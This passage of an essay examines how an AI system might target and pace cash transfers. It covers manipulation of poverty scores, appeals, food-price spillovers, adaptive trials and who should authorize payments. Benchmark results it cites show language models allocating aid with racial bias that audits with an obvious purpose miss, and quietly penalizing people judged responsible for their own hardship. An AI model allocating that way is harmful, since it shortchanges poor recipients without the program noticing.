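An allocator has to decide how much extra consumption for a better-off family would make up for leaving out a poorer one. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing the neediest alone makes sense only for someone with an extremely strong preference for redistribution. In their working paper, paying the neediest half became better than paying the half that gained most only for a planner who would accept a guaranteed $36 instead of an even chance of $0 or $100. Even planners with a stronger preference for redistribution would choose many households from outside the neediest half.

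The welfare function introduced earlier gives a closer result. With *ρ* = 1, an extra dollar is worth about 1.8 times as much to the neediest half, which slightly outweighs the 64% larger gain in the other half. The two effects roughly cancel at *ρ* = 0.8, and a lower value favors the households that gain more. This calculation uses an average for each half, so it is cruder than the researchers' own. But it shows that a fairly ordinary welfare function can favor the neediest, and that a small change in a moral assumption can redirect half of the money.

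The answer also depends on what the program is trying to improve. On an index of food security, the neediest half gained as much as the half chosen for its predicted gains. Infant deaths in the same experiment fell mainly where the predicted gains in consumption were smallest.

Part of the conflict arises because GiveDirectly paid every household the same amount. A family of eight got no more than a widow living alone, so a larger total gain for the family came at no extra cost. Paying per person or per adult, as GiveDirectly now does in Malawi, would probably narrow the difference in gain per dollar.

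Haushofer and colleagues warn that choosing recipients by their predicted gains could deepen existing inequality. Widows and households with few working-age adults seemed to gain less, and people who face discrimination may be less able to turn money into income. These groups may need larger payments, longer support or a different kind of help. The study also covers less than two years and only households poor enough to have thatched roofs, so it doesn't justify moving money to people who are comfortably off.

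Predicting gains is also harder than predicting poverty, because nobody can observe the same household both with and without a transfer. When the researchers used ordinary regression to choose recipients, the predicted gains were more than twice the actual ones, and the chosen households gained 20% less than those chosen by a method designed for the task. An allocator that compared the two methods by their predicted gains would have chosen the worse one.

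### When people change what the model sees

A rule that pays poor households gives people a reason to look poor. If a program pays households that spend little on calls, people can buy a second SIM card and use the registered one less. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found that an unusual number of households scored just below the eligibility cutoff after local officials learned how the government calculated its poverty score. But a nationwide experiment in Indonesia found little evidence that people changed their purchases to qualify.

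One defense against manipulation is to use only traits that staff can check. Sahoo and colleagues left out reported income, fertilizer use and food insecurity for this reason. Another is to make the rule hard to understand. The Afghan study suggests that a complex model may reduce manipulation because people can't tell what to change. But that protection weakens as people compare results, and it requires withholding the reasons for a decision from the person it affects.

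*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021) proposes a method that still works when everybody knows the rule. It estimates how much it costs people to change each behavior and builds those costs into the model. Suppose a program pays $1 for each weekly call a person doesn't make, and giving up calls costs that person 10 cents for the first, 20 cents for the second, and so on. The person will give up ten calls. If the program pays only 20 cents per call, they will give up two. A model that accounts for this gives less weight to behavior that people can easily change, even if that behavior was a good predictor of poverty before anyone knew the rule, and more weight to things that are hard to fake.

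The researchers tested the method in a field experiment in Kenya that paid people according to how they used their phones. Their rules outperformed those from standard machine learning when participants knew how the rules worked. The method needs good estimates of how hard it is for people to manipulate their data, and that difficulty can change. For instance, someone might start selling ready-made phone histories that make buyers look poor, so an allocator would have to keep measuring how people respond after payments begin.

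### People without phones

Novissi could not pay people without access to a mobile phone, however poor they were. The 47% figure for the rural program comes from a survey of mobile subscribers, so it excludes these people. If a fifth of the poorest people had no phone access, the program would have reached only about 38% of the poorest. The Afghan study also warns that low phone ownership, or missing data from one of the phone companies, can undermine targeting based on phone data.

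GiveDirectly supplies cheap phones, but this solves only the payment problem. A new phone has no calling history, so the model has no data for assessing its owner. Shared phones cause a similar problem because their records mix the habits of several adults. A program that relies on phone records therefore needs another way to enroll people, such as a questionnaire at a local office or a visit from staff. It could also pay everyone in the poorest places, where targeting saves the least money.

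### Appeals

With error rates this high, an appeal is the only way for many poor households to get paid. Running the same model again would usually produce the same result, so the reviewer needs new information. At around $8 per household, a program could give 200,000 rejected applicants a questionnaire for about $1.6 million. The $8 is small compared with a $1,000 lump sum, but large for a program that pays only $20 or $30 a person.

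Successful appeals also need funding. In the rural Novissi program, the model wrongly left out 53 people for every 100 the program could pay. If all of them had appealed and won, and nobody else had lost a payment, the program would have needed 53% more money. To cover those appeals from a fixed budget, it would have had to hold back about a third of its funds. Few of those left out would appeal, but an allocator that commits its whole budget to its first list of recipients will have no money for those who appeal successfully.

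Appeals correct errors unevenly. People who receive money by mistake rarely complain, and those with the least education or no phone may never learn that they can appeal. A program therefore can't treat few appeals as evidence that its model is accurate. It should also visit a random sample of the households it rejected, to estimate how many poor people it is missing and collect new data for the next version of the model.

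Secrecy makes appeals harder, because a family can't contest a score calculated from hundreds of features of its phone use. An allocator could use the complex model to decide whom to visit first and a short, published list of visible facts to decide appeals. Some people would exploit the list, but a family with a good case would know what it had to prove.

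## How fast and how widely an AI system should distribute money

An AI system that knows exactly who is poor could still do serious harm, because a payment's effects also depend on how many people nearby get one and how quickly the money arrives.

### Correct data and the wrong goal

In this illustrative example, a village has 100 households that all consume about the same amount. A program gives 65 of them enough to raise their consumption by 23%, which raises the village's total income by about 15%. Perishable foods make up 10% of every household's budget. If the supply elasticity of these foods is 1, their prices rise by 8.3%, so each household loses about 0.8% of its purchasing power whether or not it gets a transfer.

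Using accurate data, an allocator that maximizes total consumption would subtract a loss of 0.8% from a gain of 15% and rate the program as excellent. But the Philippine study found that stunting was 11 percentage points higher among children whose families just missed the cutoff. If each of the 35 unpaid families here had one young child and the effect were the same, about four more children would be stunted. The allocator would still choose the program because its goal doesn't include children's health.

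A separate limit on stunting among unpaid families' children would work better than adjusting the allocator's goal. Giving more weight to poorer people changes little, since the unpaid families are usually a bit better off than the paid ones were before the transfers. Adding children's average height to the goal could even make the program look better, because recipients' children grow taller and outnumber the others. Under a separate limit, the allocator would have to pay the other 35 households, bring in food or choose another place, however large the total gain. Somebody would also have to measure the unpaid families' children, which a program that surveys only its recipients can't do.

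Ranking places by poverty alone makes this kind of harm more likely. Suppose that 30% of households in a village on a main road are poor, and that a payment is worth 20% of average household income. Paying every poor household raises demand by 6%. With a supply elasticity of 10, prices rise by about 0.6%. In a remote village, 65% of households are poor and the same payment is worth 23% of average income, so demand rises by 15%. With a supply elasticity of 1, prices rise by 8.3%, about 15 times as much. The ranking sends money to the remote village first. Because the village is poorer, more households qualify and each payment is larger relative to local income, while bad roads make it hard for traders to bring in more food.

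An allocator shouldn't skip remote villages for that reason, since people there need the money most. But it has to plan the share of households paid, the payment size and the food supply together, instead of picking a place and then applying a standard program.

### The case for speed

About 800 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2025, and waiting for better evidence leaves them poor for longer. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* page projects that the share of the world's people in extreme poverty will rise from about 10% to 15% by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths, mainly because populations are growing fastest in the poorest countries. According to the Center for Global Development, Malawi's government plans to cut its cash program for the poorest as foreign donors withdraw, which will affect tens of thousands of families.

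In *End of extreme poverty*, Kharas, Faye and colleagues (2026) propose spending $1 billion a year for five years on a national program in one country. They argue that even if only 10% of recipients escaped poverty permanently, the program would still lift 500,000 to 1 million people out of it. Faye co-founded GiveDirectly, which would be an obvious candidate to deliver the money. The group accepts that nobody has tested the effects on exchange rates or politics at national scale, but sees this as a reason to build research into the program rather than delay it.

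Most of the harms people feared from cash transfers have been small or rare. Recipients don't usually drink more or work less, and average prices barely change.

The harm from delay is easy to overstate. If a charity has enough money for one payment per family, paying a year later mostly moves the benefit to a later year. In Kenya, transfers saved babies born around the time of payment, so a year's delay would protect next year's babies instead of this year's. That would be terrible for this year's babies, but the total number of deaths prevented might hardly change. The real losses are another year of hunger, the people who die or miss an opportunity while waiting, and the year of growth that an investment would have produced. Delay does much more harm if a budget expires unused.

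### The case for caution

Kharas and colleagues call their plan "a no-lose proposal." This is true only if the program harms nobody and the money would not have done more good elsewhere. The Philippine results suggest that such a program could harm some people, and GiveWell's estimates suggest that the money might do more good in health programs.

Some harms are also permanent. A program can correct a late payment the next month, but a child who eats too little in the first 1,000 days may never catch up. Trials in individual districts can't rule out damage to exporters across the country. If an AI system uses the same model everywhere, one wrong assumption would also cause the same mistake in thousands of villages at once.

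### What waiting is worth

A value-of-information calculation compares the cost of waiting for evidence with the expected gain from acting on it. Suppose an allocator can pay 100 areas now, or pay ten now and the other 90 a year later, once it has results. The program has a probability *p* of being harmful. If it works, each area gains *B*. If it is harmful, each area loses *H*, which includes the good the money could have done elsewhere. Waiting costs a share *c* of the benefit. If the results always reveal harm in time to stop, the expected gain from waiting, for each delayed area, is:

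*p* × *H* − (1 − *p*) × *c* × *B*

Consider a transfer that has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 200 and otherwise brings a benefit of 100, where delay reduces the benefit by 5%. Waiting avoids an expected harm of 20 and loses an expected benefit of 4.5. The table shows how large the harm must be, relative to the benefit, for waiting to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the program is harmful | Delay costs 5% of the benefit | Delay costs 20% of the benefit |
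|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 times the benefit | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.45 times | 1.8 times |
| 30% | 0.12 times | 0.47 times |

How fast and how widely to distribute money depends heavily on the chance of harm, which varies by place. An AI system might estimate that chance at 1% for well-connected villages where few households would get money, and at 30% for remote villages where most would. It should then pay the first group immediately and wait for results before paying the second, unless it can make the second program safer by covering everyone. These probabilities are guesses, but the evidence on prices supports treating the remote villages as riskier.

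Waiting for a test's results is worth less if the test is likely to miss harm. If it detects harm only half the time, the harm must be twice as large to justify waiting. Some effects are very hard to detect. Kim and VanVuren calculate that a trial as large as the Kenyan one would have only a 16% chance of detecting the shift from farming to selling that their model predicts, even in the first month, when the shift should be largest.

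A trial in one district can't detect exchange-rate effects, so waiting for its results wouldn't settle that question. Kharas and colleagues are right that only a larger program can provide that evidence. But the program could grow in steps, from 1% of GDP to 2% and then 4%, with a pause after each step to check the currency and exports.

### Paying in random order

No charity can pay a whole country on the same day, so some people have to wait. If a lottery decides the order, researchers can compare people who have been paid with people who are still waiting. In Khongoni, GiveDirectly started with the nine poorest of the 34 groups of villages, and researchers then randomized the order of the other 25.

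A direct comparison with groups still waiting is possible for only about five months. The study plan by Egger and colleagues explains how to measure later effects. Suppose households paid five months ago spend $40 a month more than those still waiting, and households paid 11 months ago spend $10 a month less than those paid five months ago. The effect after 11 months is then $30 a month. This method works only if late payments have the same effects as early ones, which may not be true once most of the area has received cash.

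The lottery made some poorer groups wait behind richer ones, but for less than a year. An allocator could reduce these delays by sorting places into a few poverty bands and randomizing the order within each band.

GiveDirectly also splits each person's transfer. According to the trial's registration, *The General Equilibrium Effects of Large Universal Cash Transfers in Malawi*, people in Chiradzulu receive $50 about one month after enrolling and $500 about two months later. The small payment can reveal stolen SIM cards or agents without cash before GiveDirectly sends most of the money, but it is far too small to show how the large payment will affect food prices.

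### Changing the odds as results arrive

Ordinary trials fix the odds of assigning a participant to each option, while adaptive trials change those odds as results come in. In Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, each option's share of new participants equals the current probability that it is the best. This helps participants, but it soon assigns almost nobody to the options that look worse, so researchers stop learning about them.

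Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, address a different problem, which is choosing one policy to adopt at full scale after the trial. If *p* is the probability that an option is best, its share of the next wave is:

*q* = *S* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

*S* is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose a charity is comparing a lump sum, monthly payments and a mix of the two, with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Thompson sampling would assign new participants in those proportions. Under Kasy and Sautmann's rule, the shares are about 46%, 35% and 20%, and no option can get more than half of a wave, so the trial keeps testing the leader against its closest rivals.

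In simulations using data from three earlier development experiments, the rule led to better final choices than fixed odds or Thompson sampling. Its theoretical support is weaker than the paper originally reported. The paper claimed that the expected loss from a wrong choice shrinks at the best possible exponential rate, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that claim was false and has since been withdrawn.

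For cash, the more serious problem is the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect anybody else, which spillovers violate. In the two hypothetical villages described at the beginning, the gap between recipients and non-recipients was $40 where neighbors lost and $20 where they gained. An adaptive algorithm that used this gap to compare two programs would steadily move people into the one that hurt their neighbors.

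Assigning whole market areas to each option would mostly solve this, but it would leave few units to learn from. Chiradzulu has only 72 markets, and each takes months to respond. A two-year trial might produce four rounds of results, some from the harvest and some from the hungry season. Adaptive methods are therefore better suited to choices with small spillovers, such as how to explain the program or whether to offer financial coaching, than to choosing saturation.

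### The refugee trial in Jordan

In 2019, the International Rescue Committee used an adaptive algorithm to assign 3,770 job seekers in Jordan, about half of them Syrian refugees, to four groups. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment*, by Caria, Gordon and colleagues, reports that one group was offered cash worth about a month's spending, another information on how to show their skills to employers, and a third support with motivation, while the fourth got nothing.

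The researchers divided people into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work experience. One time in five, the algorithm picked among the four options with equal odds. Otherwise it used Thompson sampling within the person's group, while using data from the other groups too. Every option therefore had at least a 5% chance of being picked.

The algorithm was designed to raise employment six weeks later, but on average none of the options had much effect by then. The odds of being assigned each option mostly stayed near 25%, although by the end, cash was going to 60% of new participants who were less-educated Syrian women and had never worked. Giving each group its best option would have raised employment by about 1 percentage point, or 20%.

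After four months, however, cash had raised employment among the Syrians by 3.8 percentage points, or 70%, and their earnings by 65%. The algorithm had optimized for an outcome measured too early to show the main benefit. In the researchers' simulations, optimizing for employment after two months instead could have doubled the gains of an ordinary trial.

Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, reanalyzed the data without assuming that each group has a single best option. They got generally more cautious estimates but confirmed that choosing help person by person improved employment among the Syrians. They also suggest that a targeting system isn't worth building if even the top of the confidence interval for the gain from targeting is below the cost of building the system.

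The timing problem is harder for an AI system that allocates cash, because spending rises within weeks while stunting takes months or years to appear. A system that adjusted its payments every month would respond quickly to the benefit and hardly at all to the harm.

### Watching food prices

Prices respond faster than children's height, so an allocator can use them as an early warning, but only if it tracks the right ones. In the Chiradzulu proposal, Egger and colleagues calculate that monthly data from 72 markets would reliably detect an average price rise of 3% in a single month or 1% over a year. In the illustrative village, however, an 8.3% rise in goods that make up a tenth of the budget raises the overall price level by only 0.8%, which the trial could miss even if it happened in every market. A separate index for perishable foods would avoid this.

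Collecting the data is laborious. In and around Khongoni, interviewers visited 56 markets twice a month and asked two sellers about each of up to 82 items. Software can analyze the answers immediately, but people still have to collect them in person.

### Stopping rules

Medical researchers have long set rules for stopping a trial early. Caria and colleagues note that a trial has to end if a new treatment is clearly harming all patients or curing all of them. Cash programs have no equivalent standard. Kharas and colleagues want to define "gold, silver, bronze" results for their national program in advance and appoint independent advisers. Both are good ideas, but Kharas and colleagues don't propose any result that would stop the program.

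Setting the rule in advance matters because people who have already announced a program will find reasons to continue. It also guards against false alarms. If an allocator checks 72 markets every month and reacts to any rise that would occur by chance 5% of the time, it will get three or four false alarms a month. Requiring a warning in two consecutive months cuts this to about one every six months, if each month's errors are independent, but delays the response by a month. Where the harm could be permanent and a pause would be short, more false alarms are worth accepting.

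Stopping is also slow, because people in Chiradzulu get their main payment about three months after enrolling. An allocator that enrolled 5,500 households a day would have promised money to about half a million before the first of them received that payment. Breaking those promises would hurt families who had borrowed against the money. So when a stopping rule is triggered, the allocator should normally stop enrolling people in new areas, keep its existing promises and send food to places where prices have risen. If it can't afford to owe money to that many households at once, it has to enroll people more slowly from the start.

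Researchers could also test an AI system's forecasts. According to Egger, several teams received data collected in Chiradzulu before the payments and were encouraged to set out their analyses in advance. An AI system could likewise publish its price forecast for each area before paying. If prices repeatedly rose by more than it forecast, it would lose permission to expand until somebody found out why.

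### Experiments with AI allocators

For several years, AI researchers have studied how to divide money, mostly in simulations. In 2020, a team at Salesforce introduced the AI Economist, which learned to set taxes for simulated workers who were learning how to respond. In 2022, DeepMind's Democratic AI learned to share out the proceeds of a small online investment game, and the human players preferred its rule to several standard ones in a vote.

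More recent systems use language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language model's taxes produced a better social outcome in simulation than three alternatives, including the formula economists normally use for optimal taxes. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets seven tax brackets for 100 simulated workers, who choose how many hours to work. The same small model simulates the workers and sets the taxes, so the experiment can't show that real people would respond the same way.

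A simulation can show that a system fails even under easy conditions. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on distributing tasks among 12 smaller models of varying ability. The score multiplied equality by efficiency, so an allocator needed some of both to do well. Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. Always choosing the recipient with the fewest tasks so far beat all 20, scoring 36.5 against 30.1 for the best model.

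Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the language models put efficiency ahead of equality, but their results suggest that the models gave up a lot of equality for little efficiency. A simple rule that favored the best performers reached an efficiency of 122, while no language model exceeded 70. However, the models could see only the last three rounds, which made it hard to learn who performed well, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The recipients were also computer programs with no real needs, such as food.

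Tests with written requests from fictional people come somewhat closer to aid work. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 language models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names that suggested different races and sexes. The models favored ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but put some of the same groups at a disadvantage when they ranked requests side by side.

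In another task, the models divided $10,000 among several people. The gap between races was about $36 when the requests differed only in the names, and $121 when they also described different situations, which made the test harder to recognize. An audit with an obvious purpose could therefore miss most of the bias.

The models' allocations depended far more on the reason for a person's hardship than on race or sex. The models gave less to people who seemed responsible for their own problems, as the public in Western countries tends to do. This would suit unconditional cash poorly, because that money is meant to go to people because they are poor. A language model that read case notes could reintroduce a moral test that the program had deliberately dropped, without anyone noticing.

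Small changes in instructions can also change what a model judges to be fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports that one model, Phi-4, judged a certain class of divisions fair every time by default, but only 3% of the time after researchers told it to play a selfish character.

### A trial with real people

The best evidence about algorithmic allocation comes from Switzerland, although it involves places to live instead of money. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,000 refugee cases, each an individual or a family, between 2020 and 2023. For half of them, an algorithm recommended cantons (Swiss regions) to maximize overall employment. The other half got random recommendations. Both halves had the same quotas, so the algorithm couldn't send everyone to the cantons with the most jobs.

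Over three years, the share of months in which refugees worked was 2.2 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33) in the half assigned to the algorithm, a gain of about 10% over the base of 22.3%. At the three-year mark, the share of cases with at least one person working was 5.2 percentage points higher.

The algorithm had no clear effect for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but the gain for those placed in 2022 and 2023 was 3.9 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had warned in advance that a model trained on pre-pandemic data might do badly during the pandemic. A cash allocator could cause the same problem itself, because it would learn from villages where few people had money and then change those villages by paying most of their residents.

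Placement officers made the final decisions and didn't know which recommendations came from the algorithm. The estimated gain was 2.5 points for refugees who went where the algorithm recommended, compared with 2.2 for everyone in the half assigned to the algorithm. Leaving the final decision to people therefore seems to have reduced the benefit only slightly, at least at a pace of about 600 cases a year.

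### Who may authorize payments

Donors can decide what to do with their money, and recipients can decide whether to take it. In Khongoni, GiveDirectly's staff approached each village chief, explained the program at a village-wide meeting and then visited households. People learned the amount and the schedule before enrolling themselves by phone. GiveDirectly also works with Malawi's government on community engagement and on links to other aid programs.

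None of this gives a say to people in the next village who shop at the same market. A vote inside the village may not protect those who are left out either, since the 65 households due to receive money in the example village could outvote the other 35.

National governments are the obvious bodies to speak for everyone affected, since they manage the currency and run the clinics. Kharas and colleagues want a willing government as a partner, but they write that starting requires only "a handful of actors with the means and the will." GiveDirectly's *We know cash transfers improve lives. Can they transform entire economies?* (2026) lists what relationship large programs should have with governments as one of five open research questions.

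There is a serious case for acting without official permission when good evidence shows that cash helps on average. Migrants send money home without asking the state, and few people think they should have to ask. A government may refuse a program because it would help an ethnic group the government disfavors, or because officials can't take a share. Recipients can refuse the money, and most who receive it are better off. Requiring consent from everyone who might lose would let one person, such as a shopkeeper, block a program that feeds a thousand families.

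The case against starts with the people who can't refuse the program's effects. A family that receives nothing can't refuse higher egg prices, and its neighbors' gains don't compensate it unless someone pays it. Good average results are also a poor guide to what will happen in a particular village, as the Philippine program showed. The comparison with migrants fails at large scale because no single migrant can move a country's exchange rate. GiveDirectly compares its payments in Malawi to giving every American adult $114,000. Few Americans would accept a foreign foundation doing that without consulting their government, even if it had excellent trial evidence from other countries. A charity with staff in the village can also ask people for consent, unlike a doctor treating an unconscious patient.

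Asking also produces information that an allocator working from satellite images would miss. People at a village meeting may know that the bridge is out, that the only trader is the chief's brother, or that everyone will need money in January rather than May.

Whether a payment is justified depends more on its size than on the quality of the evidence about average effects. Good evidence that transfers help on average can justify paying willing people sums too small to affect anyone else, even if a hostile government objects, provided the payments don't endanger recipients. Payments large enough to change prices or the value of the currency for people who had no say also need approval from a public authority that those people can hold to account, along with protection for the families left out. Where no such authority exists, a charity should keep payments small relative to the local economy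 or pay everyone in the market area.

Officials couldn't check 5,500 households a day one by one, but they would need to approve only about seven groups of villages a day if each had about 800 households, as in Khongoni. The AI system could be allowed to pause enrollment by itself, because a mistaken pause would only cause a delay. It would need human approval to enter a new country, raise saturation or pay faster than anyone had tested.
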